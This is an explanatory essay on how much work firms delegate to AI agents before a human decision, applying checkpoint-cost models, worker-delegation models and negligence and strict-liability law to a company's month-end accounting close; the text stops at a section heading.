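# What could keep people planning the work of AI agents: liability, insurance, licensing, regulation, error costs and trust

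## What delegation grain is, and what holding it in the middle would mean

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as opening files, running code or posting entries in an accounting program. *Delegation grain* is how much work people let an agent complete before a person next decides something. The grain is fine when each piece of work is a single step and coarse when it is a whole project. At an intermediate grain, people choose the subgoals, which are bounded pieces of a larger task, each with its own test of completion. The agent then carries out each subgoal without approval of its individual steps.

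As agents become more reliable, firms face growing cost pressure to hand over larger pieces of work, because human time costs money and competitors may already have stopped paying for it. It is unclear whether anything counters that pressure strongly enough to keep delegation in the middle. The usual candidates are liability, insurance, licensing, regulation, the consequences of visible errors and users' trust.

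### One month's accounts, handed over three ways

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close the books. They check the company's records against the bank's (reconciliation), record costs the company has run up but not yet paid (accruals) and draft a report. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) turns this work into a test for AI agents, with 160 tasks across ten invented companies, or 16 per company. Most tasks are about the size of a subgoal, such as reconciling an account, building a schedule of accruals or explaining why spending departed from the budget. The test's public page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, lists the files of one sample company, a small Philadelphia law firm. They include 17 workpapers, among them bank reconciliations, a payroll accrual and a reserve for bad debts. Sixteen is therefore a reasonable number of subgoals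 for a small company's close. The number of individual entries varies far more between companies, so this example assumes 1,000.

A person makes one decision when the work starts and another at the end of each piece, when they accept the result or send it back and choose what comes next. Work split into *n* pieces therefore has *n* + 1 such decisions.

| How the company hands over the close | Pieces | Human decisions | What the person still settles |
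|---|---|---|---|
| By the entry (fine) | 1,000 | 1,001 | Each amount, account and date |
| By the subgoal (intermediate) | 16 | 17 | Which jobs to do, in what order, and whether each result is fit to build on |
| As a whole (coarse) | 1 | 2 | Whether to start, and whether to accept the finished books |

Most of the decisions removed in going from 1,001 to 17 follow from a bookkeeping rule. Going from 17 to 2 removes fewer decisions but matters more, because the person no longer controls the plan. With 17 decisions, an accountant who sees something odd in the bank reconciliation can hold back the accruals, ask for one supplier's bills again, or add a job that nobody had thought of. If she sees only the finished books, she can accept them, reject them or investigate.

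Firms can already buy the two larger sizes of delegation. In *Agents for financial services*, a May 2026 product announcement, the AI company Anthropic offers a "general ledger reconciler", which does one kind of subgoal, and a "month-end closer", which runs the close checklist, prepares the journal entries and produces the reports.

The accounting test suggests that neither is yet safe to leave alone. In July, the best of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. By late November, the top score on Mercor's leaderboard had reached 71.5%. The set had shrunk to 100 tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it is fairly clear that performance is improving. Mercor still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books. For now, a person who checks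 each subgoal will find plenty to correct, and the difficult case is when she no longer finds much.

### What the older scales measure

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and the ten-level scale named after them became the standard reference. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer goes from offering options to recommending one, to acting if the person approves, to acting unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without involving the person.

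A single ladder can't show that a machine does one part of a job and leaves another alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. One system can automate each function to a different degree. Accounting software might fetch the bank data and flag mismatches by itself, leave a person to decide how to treat each one, and then post the correction automatically. Parasuraman and colleagues judged how far to automate mainly by the effects on human performance, and secondarily by reliability and the severity of the consequences.

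For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the role of the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design choice separate from capability. Their five roles run as follows:

- An *operator* makes the long-range plan and calls on the agent for help.
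- A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
- A *consultant* comments on a plan that the agent has drafted, and gives direction when the agent asks.
- An *approver* steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or wants to take a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

All three schemes cover things that grain leaves out. The ten levels show how person and machine share authority over a decision, and the four functions show which kind of mental work the machine does. The five roles show whether the user can edit the work, pause it, or only stop it. Two companies that both hand over the close by the subgoal could differ on all of these points.

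But the schemes do not specify how much work each decision covers. Someone who approves 1,000 entries one at a time and someone who approves one finished set of books can be on the same rung of the ten-level ladder. The five roles come closer to describing grain because they take into account who plans. Even so, the accountant who hands over subgoals is an operator for the close as a whole and nearly an observer while any one reconciliation is running. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists granularity (how large an objective the request contains) and autonomy (how freely the agent may pursue it) as separate properties of a delegated task.

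### Why anyone wants the middle, and what it costs

The main attraction of a middle grain is that people keep the long-range plan. Each AI agent does a short task with a defined end and needs no authority over what happens afterwards. If an agent is responsible for the whole monthly close rather than just a bank reconciliation, it can carry a misunderstanding into the accruals, the report and next month's opening balances before anybody looks. Feng and colleagues doubt that fully autonomous agents are worth their risks in most cases, partly because simple errors can compound in this way.

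Checkpoints (points at which work stops until a person has reviewed it or chosen the next subgoal) also make mistakes easier to trace. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent that works through 20,000 invoice lines. If the final ledger is wrong, a person can't tell from the ledger alone whether the agent looked up the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment, dropped an invoice or slipped onto the wrong record and stayed there. In one benchmark covered by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the root cause of a failure lay a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the strongest baseline method identified the exact step only 13.2% of the time. A check after each subgoal leaves fewer steps to search for the error.

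This second argument is a weaker case for keeping *people* in the middle than it seems. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until someone or something can verify each part, and they intend the advice for AI delegators as well as human ones. A supervising AI could divide the close into 16 subgoals and test every result. The company would then have its engineering checkpoints, but no human decisions between the first and the last. A human has to choose the subgoals only if the aim is to keep people planning the work.

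Another, older motive is to keep people involved in the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how researchers had come to see intermediate levels of automation as a way to do this, so that operators knew what the system was doing and coped better when they had to step in.

Reviewing each subgoal takes time and attention. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, sixteen take 5 hours and 20 minutes a month, compared with nearly 17 hours for checking 1,000 entries at a minute each. An accountant with ten such clients has 160 reviews to do, many of them in the same few days, and an agent that finishes at midnight has to wait until morning. The reviewer's 20 minutes can easily cost more than the agent's work, since Benchek and colleagues experimented with budgets of between $1 and $50 per task. Reviewers' attention also declines. Tomašev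 and colleagues warn that human experts become a bottleneck, because following long chains of machine reasoning and switching between contexts makes errors harder to detect. Economic models can address how far apart to put the checkpoints, but measuring how well people review requires experiments.

Holding delegation grain in the middle still keeps some of the gains from AI. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, summarises a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days faster than those who did not. The accountants with AI used it mainly for bookkeeping and made the harder judgments themselves.

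### A signature without a plan

A person's involvement is *nominal* when they sign or approve the work but neither choose the subgoals nor examine the work enough to change it.

Suppose a law requires a qualified accountant to sign the monthly report. If she delegates the monthly close to an agent one subgoal at a time, she signs after seeing 16 results, each of which she could have sent back. If an agent runs the whole close, she may sign the same form after spending five minutes with a summary. The company complies with the law in both cases. Such a rule can preserve the signature even when the accountant no longer chooses the subgoals, and counting signatures would not reveal the change.

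The products make the slide easy. Anthropic offers finance agents that either work alongside an analyst or run autonomously, for instance on a nightly schedule. In both cases it promises that users will review and approve the work before it goes to a client or gets filed. That promise would hold whether users controlled the work carefully or hardly at all. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" when the user's role shrinks to that of approver. A mild form of this already appears in the accounting study. Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, but junior staff, Murray reports, were more likely to accept outputs at face value even when the system had flagged them as uncertain.

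Nominal involvement is different from coarse grain. An auditor who scrutinizes a finished set of books and makes the company redo them does real work at a coarse grain. A clerk who clicks "approve" 1,000 times without reading is only nominally involved, even though the grain is as fine as possible.

### Six forces and a test

Each of the six candidates would affect the company differently. Liability makes the company, its accountant or the software maker pay when wrong accounts cause harm. Insurance turns that risk into a premium, and an insurer can also make human review a condition of cover. Licensing reserves certain acts, such as signing an audit opinion, for qualified people. Regulation can require whoever runs an AI system to keep a person in charge of it, whether or not that person is qualified. Visible errors cost money through rework, late reports and lost clients, even when no court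 or official is involved. Trust affects how much the user is willing to delegate. A finance director who has once had to withdraw a report may go back to checking every reconciliation, whatever the measured error rate.

The most important property of a force is how its effect changes as AI improves. A *stabilizing* force keeps delegation at a given grain even as the AI becomes more reliable. A *delaying* force slows the move to coarser delegation but weakens as reliability rises. The two can look identical in any one year because, under either, accountants, for example, still check the reconciliations.

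Forces also differ in how they affect the company. A *price-like* force makes errors more expensive but lets the user choose the grain; liability for damages is the standard example. A *rule-like* force requires a human act, such as a licensed professional's signature, whatever the error rate. Insurance is price-like when the insurer raises the premium and rule-like when it writes a condition into the policy. Trust fits neither label well.

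The test for each force is whether it still binds when the AI errs a hundred times less often. Some modest, invented figures show why this test is hard to pass. Suppose half of all subgoals come back with a mistake, each uncaught mistake costs the company $2,000, and a $20 review catches every mistake. The company then faces eight mistakes a month, and review saves an expected $1,000 per subgoal, so any sensible manager would keep it. If the error rate falls to one subgoal in 200, there is about one mistake a year. Review then saves an expected $10 per subgoal but costs $20, so cost pressure favors dropping it. The cost of an uncaught mistake would have to double for review to break even, and rise a hundredfold to restore the original incentive.

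Price-like forces therefore tend to delay coarser delegation rather than prevent it, unless the harm from each remaining error grows as errors become rarer. This could happen because a mistake in a coarser handover may spread further before anyone finds it. A rule-like force does not depend on the cost of errors, but it does depend on legislators and professional bodies keeping the rule, and companies that pay $20 to save $10 will object to it.

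A uniform hundredfold fall is an assumption, and some evidence suggests the fall would not be uniform. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets and classified the causes of wrong final figures. Among the stronger agents, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading the instructions or lacking professional judgment, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. One typical misreading was to pay a full month's salary twice a month. A person who chose the subgoal knows what she meant by it and is well placed to catch such mistakes, so if misreadings proved hard to reduce, human checks in the middle would keep their value for longer than the $10 figure suggests. However, the study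 compared agents at one moment, and it gives little reason to expect that misreadings will always be hard to reduce.

Passing the test is also not enough. A law that still requires an accountant's signature after the hundredfold fall passes, but by then the accountant may be making 17 decisions every month or two.

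## Economic models of when a middle level is cheapest

A manager who doubts that a review is worth $20 can review less often instead of dropping reviews altogether, but mistakes will then run on for longer before anyone finds them. The illustrative model below uses invented figures to calculate the cheapest spacing of checkpoints and show how it changes as agents improve.

### How far apart to put the checkpoints

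Suppose an agent works through a long series of steps and stops after every *k* steps for a review that costs *h*. Each step goes wrong with a small probability *p*. A mistake costs *c* for each step until the next checkpoint, because later work builds on it. A stretch of *k* steps contains *pk* mistakes on average, and a typical mistake runs for half the stretch, so the expected damage is *pk* × *ck*/2. Dividing the review and the damage by *k* gives

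cost per step = h/k + pck/2

Moving the checkpoints apart lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest at

k* = √(2h/(pc))

With *h* = $20, *c* = $1 and *p* = 1%, the best spacing is about 63 steps. The company with 1,000 entries a month would then have about 16 checkpoints, the same as the number of subgoals in its monthly close. If the agent errs a hundred times less often, the best spacing is about 632 steps, or one or two checkpoints a month.

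| Chance of a mistake (p) | Cost of a review (h) | Damage per step (c) | Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints per 1,000 entries | Reviews plus damage per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $1 | 63 (cheapest) | 16 | $632 |
| 0.01% | $20 | $1 | 632 (cheapest) | 1–2 | $63 |
| 0.01% | $20 | $100 | 63 (cheapest) | 16 | $632 |
| 0.01% | $20 | $1 | 63 (legal maximum) | 16 | $319 |
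| 0.01% | $0.20 | $1 | 63 (cheapest) | 16 | $6 |

In the model, a mistake already does more harm when checkpoints are farther apart. The average mistake costs $32 when they are 63 steps apart and $316 when they are 632 apart. But mistakes become a hundred times rarer while the harm from each rises tenfold, so checkpoints still move farther apart. The distance between them grows more slowly than reliability improves because it rises with the square root of reliability.

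Liability for damages works through *c*, much as the courts' negligence formula weighs a precaution against the harm it would prevent. To keep the checkpoints 63 steps apart after the hundredfold improvement, the damage per step would have to rise from $1 to $100. A price-like force such as liability therefore has to grow with each improvement to keep the spacing the same, while a rule-like force fixes the spacing directly. In the fourth row, the company spends $285 a month more on reviews than it would choose to and avoids about $28 of damage. The difference of about $256 a month is one measure of how strongly the company will oppose the rule.

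A rule about spacing also does not constrain *h*. If $20 buys 20 minutes of an accountant's time, the 20 cents in the last row buys 12 seconds. Cheap reviews keep the checkpoints close together, but no accountant can examine a reconciliation in 12 seconds, so either her involvement is nominal or software does the checking.

The model assumes that mistakes are rare and independent, that every review costs the same, and that the company bears all the damage. It also assumes that a review catches every error at the next checkpoint and that repairs are free. Most changes to these assumptions alter the numbers more than the conclusion:

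- If each review catches only half of the outstanding mistakes, a typical mistake runs for one and a half stretches, and the best spacing at *p* = 1% shrinks from 63 steps to 37. It still grows tenfold when mistakes become a hundred times rarer.
- If damage compounds, so that it rises with the square of the distance to the checkpoint, the hundredfold improvement stretches the spacing 4.6 times instead of ten.
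- If a review costs more in simple proportion to the length of the stretch, the extra cost per step is constant and the best spacing does not change.

The conclusion does change if long stretches are disproportionately hard to review. Suppose a review costs $20 plus a tenth of a cent times the square of the number of steps. The best spacing between reviews then never exceeds 141 steps, however reliable the agent becomes. This would be a stabilizing force, provided that reviewers do the extra work on long stretches and don't skim.

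### Paying for accuracy

Firms can also pay to make mistakes rarer, and the last few points of accuracy may cost so much that people remain the cheaper way to finish the job. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to deploy. Its total cost is

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × labor cost without AI + cost of the AI system

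Here δ is the share of the task that AI could do, and *r* is the fraction of human time on that share that the system saves. More accuracy raises *r*, but the cost of accuracy is convex, meaning that each gain costs more than the last, because extra data, longer training and larger models all bring diminishing returns. The firm stops improving accuracy when the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves. If that happens before the system is as accurate as the job requires, people do the rest, and partial automation is the cheapest arrangement.

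Li and colleagues calculate *r* from entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible answers. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice among 500 has 6.2. A trained system removes much of the uncertainty but not all of it. Competent workers also make some mistakes, so the job requires them to remove only part of it. The labor saved is the ratio of the two reductions:

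r = (task entropy − uncertainty the AI leaves) / (task entropy − uncertainty a competent worker leaves)

If a yes-or-no task starts at 0.69, the AI leaves 0.20 and a worker would leave 0.10, then *r* is 0.49/0.59, or 83%.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 configurations to estimate the cost of accuracy. On a two-answer task, a small configuration saved 80.4% of the labor. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raised the saving only to 91.1%. On a 500-answer task, the same expansion raised the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%.

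They then applied the model to 420 tasks in the US economy that rely on sight, such as inspecting baggage or classifying animals. A 2023 survey of 3,778 people supplied the normal error rates for each job. The respondents were members of an online panel who said they knew the occupation, though the paper calls them domain experts. For a firm that builds its own systems, automation is cheaper than human labor for 10.8% of the visual work, measured by wages and benefits. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. The remaining 89.2% stays with people, mainly because a system costs about $3.5 million in engineering over five years, whatever its accuracy.

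Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run optimum rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their argument is reasonable, though limited. If each gain in accuracy always costs more than the last, and the resulting labor savings do not grow to match, a firm can have a permanent reason to stop short of full automation.

The paper's own results for shared systems instead favor full automation. When one system serves every firm in the economy that has the same task, its fixed cost is spread so widely that automation is worthwhile for 99.6% of the spending, with 95.8 percentage points from full automation and 3.8 from partial automation. The cost curve is still convex, but it rarely keeps firms from automating fully because so many share the cost. Even when firms share systems only within a narrow industry group, those that automate partially automate an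 average of 93.4% of the visual work.

AI agents look much more like the shared case. A company that buys an agent to do its month-end close does not pay to train the underlying model, and the developer can recover the cost of a more accurate model from all its customers. Li and colleagues left out very large models mainly because they study models fine-tuned for a single task, but they also note that the very large ones would "trivially achieve full automation" on tasks of reasonable complexity. They argue that their mechanism extends to language models because these also show diminishing returns to scale. That may be true, but the 11% figure depends on a fixed cost per firm that buyers of agents mostly avoid.

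There are two better reasons to think that part of the result still holds. First, long tasks require far more accuracy at each step. If mistakes are independent, an agent that errs on 1% of steps has almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, while an agent that errs on 0.01% succeeds about nine times in ten. Long tasks therefore require accuracy in the range that is most expensive to reach. Second, some knowledge is specific to one company, such as how it treats an awkward supplier. If every company has to pay to teach an agent these things, part of the firm-level calculation applies again.

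The entropy measure carries over less well. Li and colleagues base it partly on the Hick–Hyman law, a laboratory finding that people's reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of a choice. An accountant who knows that three of 1,000 entries are wrong faces little uncertainty, but unless the agent can point to the doubtful ones, she may have to check all 1,000. Her checking time then doesn't fall in proportion to the uncertainty, so partial automation saves less than the formula implies.

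Even where partial automation is optimal, the person may not do the planning. In the paper's radiology example, the AI narrows a long list of possible findings and the radiologist decides among those that remain. This division of labor lasts, but the radiologist does not choose the subgoals.

### Why workers may jump over the middle

The firm in that model obtains exactly as much human work as it needs. In practice an employee often decides, largely unobserved, how much to hand over and how carefully to check it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. A worker picks *d*, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent on checking the result. Her utility is

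U(d, s) = b·P(d, s) − ℓ·(1 − P(d, s)) − cost(d, s)

where *b* is her benefit from success, ℓ her loss from failure and *P* the probability of success. Let *w* be her own chance of doing the task correctly, *a* the AI's chance, and φ(*s*) the probability that her checking detects an AI error. A detected error means that she does the task herself. Then

P(d, s) = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

If manual work costs her *m*, checking costs her *v*(*s*) and the AI's own work is free, her total cost is

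cost(d, s) = (1 − d)m + d[v(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)m]

For any given amount of checking, every term in the worker's utility is either constant or proportional to *d*. Utility is therefore a straight line in *d* and is highest at one end, so the worker delegates everything or nothing. Because the worker also chooses whether to check, three kinds of behavior are possible: manual work, verified delegation and pure delegation, which means accepting the AI's output unchecked.

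The jump can be abrupt, as the paper's default figures show (*b* = 8, ℓ = 6, *w* = 75% and *a* = 65%). For a rational worker who judges the AI accurately but is too poor at checking to bother with it, delegation lowers the chance of success by ten points. That reduces her expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 but saves her the effort *m*. She therefore does every task by hand if *m* is 1.3, but delegates every one if *m* is 1.5, for a net gain of 0.1 per task. Her employer has more at stake (14 for success, 12 for failure) and bears only 30% of her effort, so it loses 2.15 on each task she delegates when *m* is 1.5.

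A better AI can make this worse for a time. If *a* rises to 70%, pure delegation becomes worthwhile for anyone whose effort exceeds 0.7, so some workers start delegating even though their employers would prefer them to carry on by hand. With these figures, that loss disappears once the AI is as good as the worker.

Verified delegation is the closest of the three to an intermediate grain if each task is a subgoal. The utility function multiplies the benefit of checking by the AI's error rate, 1 − *a*, so checking is worth less when the AI makes fewer errors. With the default figures and an effort of 1.5, a worker checks the output if her skill at detecting errors exceeds 0.16 on the paper's scale. If the AI errs one hundredth as often, the threshold rises to about 16. Checking is therefore a delaying force in this model, as in the checkpoint model.

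Partial delegation becomes optimal again when Huang and colleagues subtract δ*d*² from the worker's utility. This term represents the friction of fitting AI into a workflow, which grows faster than the amount delegated. The best choice is now *d* = *f*/(2δ), up to a maximum of 1, where *f* is the net gain from delegating everything, before friction. With their value of δ = 0.1, the worker with a gain of 0.1 delegates half her tasks. But partial delegation is optimal only within a narrow range of success rates. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 66%, her gain passes 0.2 and she delegates everything.

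How long partial delegation lasts therefore depends on the size of the friction. If the AI never erred and the other figures stayed the same, this worker would keep some tasks only if δ exceeded 2.5, which is 25 times the paper's value. Friction that large would keep delegation partial, but only if it persisted while firms redesigned their work around agents, and redesign is the obvious way to remove it.

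The evidence for the model is thin, and Huang and colleagues present their one exercise with real data as a demonstration, not a test. In it, a single clinician read chest X-rays for 38 cases. With AI help, her average time per case fell by about a third compared with working alone, and the share of her readings that were entirely correct fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. That fits a worker who saves effort but produces somewhat lower-quality work, though 38 cases from one person are not enough to establish it.

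### Cost pressure and the people who can check

Workers and managers can therefore have private reasons to stop checking, and competition adds pressure to check less. In the checkpoint example, a company that reviews every 63 steps spends $319 on work that costs its competitor $63. The competitor can charge less or keep the difference, so the first company has to cut its reviews or find customers who will pay for them.

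The pressure is stronger when somebody else bears part of the damage. Suppose a company pays for only a quarter of the harm from its mistakes, and its clients or creditors bear the rest. Because *c* is under a square root, the company will put its checkpoints twice as far apart, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into a theory of why the present arrangement, in which people supervise AI closely, is unstable. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is

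wage × time until an error would show ÷ experience of the checker

Checking work can take milliseconds, as when a programmer sees a compiler error, or years, as when a venture capitalist waits to learn whether an investment was sound. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, but they can afford to verify it only if verification costs no more than a budget, *B*. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but *B* stays the same, so firms can automate a growing number of tasks that they can't afford to verify. They deploy agents on these tasks anyway if they expect their own losses from failure to be smaller than the cost of checking.

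Here, people move away from the middle level and review less because finding mistakes costs too much. In the checkpoint model, they do so because there are fewer mistakes to find. An outside observer would see fewer checkpoints in both cases, but reviewing less is efficient only when there is less to find. When review is too expensive, many mistakes may remain, and hidden damage builds up.

Catalini and colleagues add two reasons to expect human checking to get worse. The first, which they call the "missing junior loop", is that people learn to recognize bad work by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior tasks also stops training its future reviewers. In the simple version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on execution or simulated practice and fades at a constant rate. If, for illustration, it fades by 10% a year, experience settles at 5 units when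 staff spend half their time on execution, but at 1 unit when they spend a tenth. Verification then costs five times as much, so in the checkpoint example a $20 review would cost $100, and the best spacing would grow from 63 steps to 141 even if the agent did not improve.

The second reason is the "codifier's curse". An expert's corrections to an agent become training data, so the agent needs less of her help the next time. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold this knowledge, but any one of them can earn money by supplying it, and if she refuses, a colleague with similar experience may supply it instead.

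These arguments are plausible and clearly stated, but Catalini and colleagues have not estimated the model's main quantities. For the junior loop, they cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others. This is evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but not yet that reviewers have become worse, which would take years to appear. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, and tools that show experts what an agent did could reveal errors sooner. Catalini and colleagues discuss both, along with systems that behave more cautiously when oversight weakens.

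They are more skeptical of using AI to check AI, because a checker that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the same mistakes. The strength of this objection depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap. The model assumes a large penalty for overlap without measuring it. If independent AI checkers turn out to work well, checking would become cheap again, but people's role in it would not grow.

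Liability and insurance raise *B* in this theory, since a firm that must pay for failures will spend more to prevent them. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend making firms bear more of the risk, and they expect firms that can stand behind their agents' work to prosper. Competition can thus favor checked work if customers can recognize it. But they recommend that companies use a "sandwich", in which people state the aim, machines carry it out and people verify the result. Unless a company repeats this for each subgoal, people make only two decisions, as in a coarse handover. Catalini argued in an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that calls to restrict AI to augmenting human work are unlikely to survive competitive pressure.

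### Why sellers offer several levels at once

Buyers can choose only from what developers sell, though the models so far let them choose any level of delegation. Developers may have their own reasons to limit autonomy. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), published on November 30, studies a provider that offers a menu of products. Each product has a price, a ceiling on autonomy (the share of the work that the AI may do) and a level of interface richness (the tools a user has for guiding and overseeing the AI).

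Users differ in what Caro-Burnett calls readiness, the value they get from error-free delegation. A user who keeps control receives 1, and one who delegates everything to a flawless AI receives *x*, which is greater than 1. The provider cannot observe *x*. If it sold a high level of autonomy cheaply to users with low readiness, those with high readiness would buy the cheap version too. The provider therefore restricts the cheaper product so that users with high readiness will pay for the expensive one. Software companies and airlines have long used the same tactic.

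In the optimal menu, autonomy and interface richness both rise with readiness, and several levels coexist. In May 2026, Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI configurations with help from ChatGPT and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and interface richness. Among the 14 general-purpose commercial products, the correlation was 0.90. These results match the prediction, but a simpler possible explanation is that an agent that does more needs more controls.

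In this model, the restriction can persist even as AI becomes reliable. Suppose that *x* is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, that the AI makes no errors, and that supplying a share *q* of autonomy costs the provider *q*²/2. A user with *x* = 2 gains 1 from full delegation, which is enough to justify supplying it. But the provider also counts the revenue it would lose if users with higher readiness switched to the cheaper offer meant for her. That loss lowers the provider's return to 0.5, so it limits her autonomy to one half. Overall, about half of users get partial autonomy, the quarter with the highest readiness get full autonomy, and the quarter with the lowest get none.

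A cap of this kind passes the hundredfold test and is neither price-like nor rule-like in the usual sense, but it requires a provider with considerable market power. Caro-Burnett models one seller making take-it-or-leave-it offers, and a competitor could win the middle user by selling full autonomy to her. In the model, better AI also raises the autonomy of active users and extends service to less ready ones, at least where the menu changes smoothly. The model explains why a market contains several levels at once better than it explains why any particular user would stay at one of them.

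### Which assumptions decide the matter

The models differ most on who pays for accuracy. The convex costs in Li and colleagues' model can keep automation partial for a long time if each firm must buy its own accuracy, but the same equations favor nearly full automation if a few developers spread the cost over millions of users. Evidence on how much each company spends to adapt an agent to its own work would help settle which case applies.

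The price of review relative to the rate of error matters almost as much. In the checkpoint model, the spacing between reviews stays the same if reviews become cheaper as fast as mistakes become rarer. Catalini and colleagues expect human review to become more expensive, which would widen the spacing faster than improved reliability alone would. The models also differ on whether the change is gradual. With the straight-line payoff of Huang and colleagues, a workplace could keep its checks for years and then lose them within months, so a long period of stability would be weak evidence that the middle level will last.

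The values of *h*, *p* and *c* have to come from records of deployed agents, and a cost model cannot determine whether legislators will keep a rule that has become expensive. None of these models includes a separate value for human planning. In Huang and colleagues' model, *d* is the chance that a worker hands over a task that someone has already defined. Catalini and colleagues put steering and verification into a single category of human time. Even the checkpoint model, the only one in which the size of the piece varies, treats a $20 review by an accountant and a $20 review by a program as equivalent. It can show when stopping to check is worth the money, but not why a person should choose the next subgoal.

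## Liability in statutes, court rulings and legal guidance

In the checkpoint model, a company bears the full cost of the damage its agent does. In practice, its share depends on who can sue it, what they have to prove and whether it can pay. Under some rules, it also depends on how closely a person supervised the agent, so liability can affect delegation grain directly as well as through the cost of mistakes.

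### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to close a client's books. The agent counts some customers' payments twice, so the client thinks it has more cash than it does and pays a dividend it cannot afford. The client can sue the accounting firm under their contract. Whether the firm can recover the money from the agent's developer depends mainly on the contract between them. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes contract as the main way to divide losses among the companies that build, sell and use AI.

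A bank that relied on the accounts when it lent to the client has no contract with the accounting firm, so it would probably have to sue in negligence. It must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable loss. English courts are reluctant to find such a duty when the loss is purely financial. In professional negligence, which covers accountants, doctors and lawyers, the standard is that of a competent member of the profession, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it.

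Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. It does not extend to the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person. If an accountant carelessly approved the double counting, her firm is liable for her carelessness. If no employee checked the agent's work, the claimant has to show that the firm deployed the agent carelessly, which may be harder. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thought employer-style liability for AI could be useful but found that it had mostly been rejected or neglected. Some organizations also owe duties they cannot pass to anyone else. A British hospital trust, for example, can be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

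Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. In Britain, this generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The European Union has recently extended product liability to software.

### When a firm may stop reviewing

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that had broken loose in New York harbor, expressed negligence as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

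B < P × L

Suppose a review costs $30 and catches 80% of mistakes, each of which causes $5,000 of harm. If the agent errs on 1% of jobs, a review prevents an expected $40 of harm (0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000), which is more than it costs, so a firm that skips it is negligent. At an error rate of 0.5%, a review prevents only $20 of harm, and the firm can skip it without being negligent. The review's cost equals the harm it is expected to prevent at an error rate of 0.75%.

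Strict liability, under which the firm pays for all harm however careful it was, leads to the same decision in a different way. The last two columns show the firm's cost per job, including the review and any mistakes that get through.

| Error rate | Harm a review prevents | Negligent to skip it? | Strict liability: cost with review | Strict liability: cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 | Yes | $40 | $50 |
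| 0.5% | $20 | No | $35 | $25 |
| 0.01% | $0.40 | No | $30.10 | $0.50 |

Under both negligence and strict liability, the firm stops reviewing once the error rate falls below 0.75%. At 0.5%, a firm liable only for negligence pays nothing, and its victims bear an expected loss of $25 per job. Under strict liability the firm pays that $25, which gives it a reason to buy a better agent or take on less risky work. It can still choose how finely to plan the agent's work.

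Neither kind of liability passes the hundredfold test for human review. But at an error rate of 0.01%, a software check that cost 10 cents and caught half the mistakes would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent an average of 25 cents of harm. The formula could therefore require automated checking long after it stopped requiring human review.

Courts rarely have such precise figures. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that with AI the burden of checking is poorly defined, and that courts may fall back on hindsight, inferring carelessness from the accident itself. A cautious firm might then keep reviewing well below 0.75%. This extra caution comes from uncertainty, so it will probably fade as firms and courts gather records of how often agents fail.

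### Professionals who use AI, and those who don't

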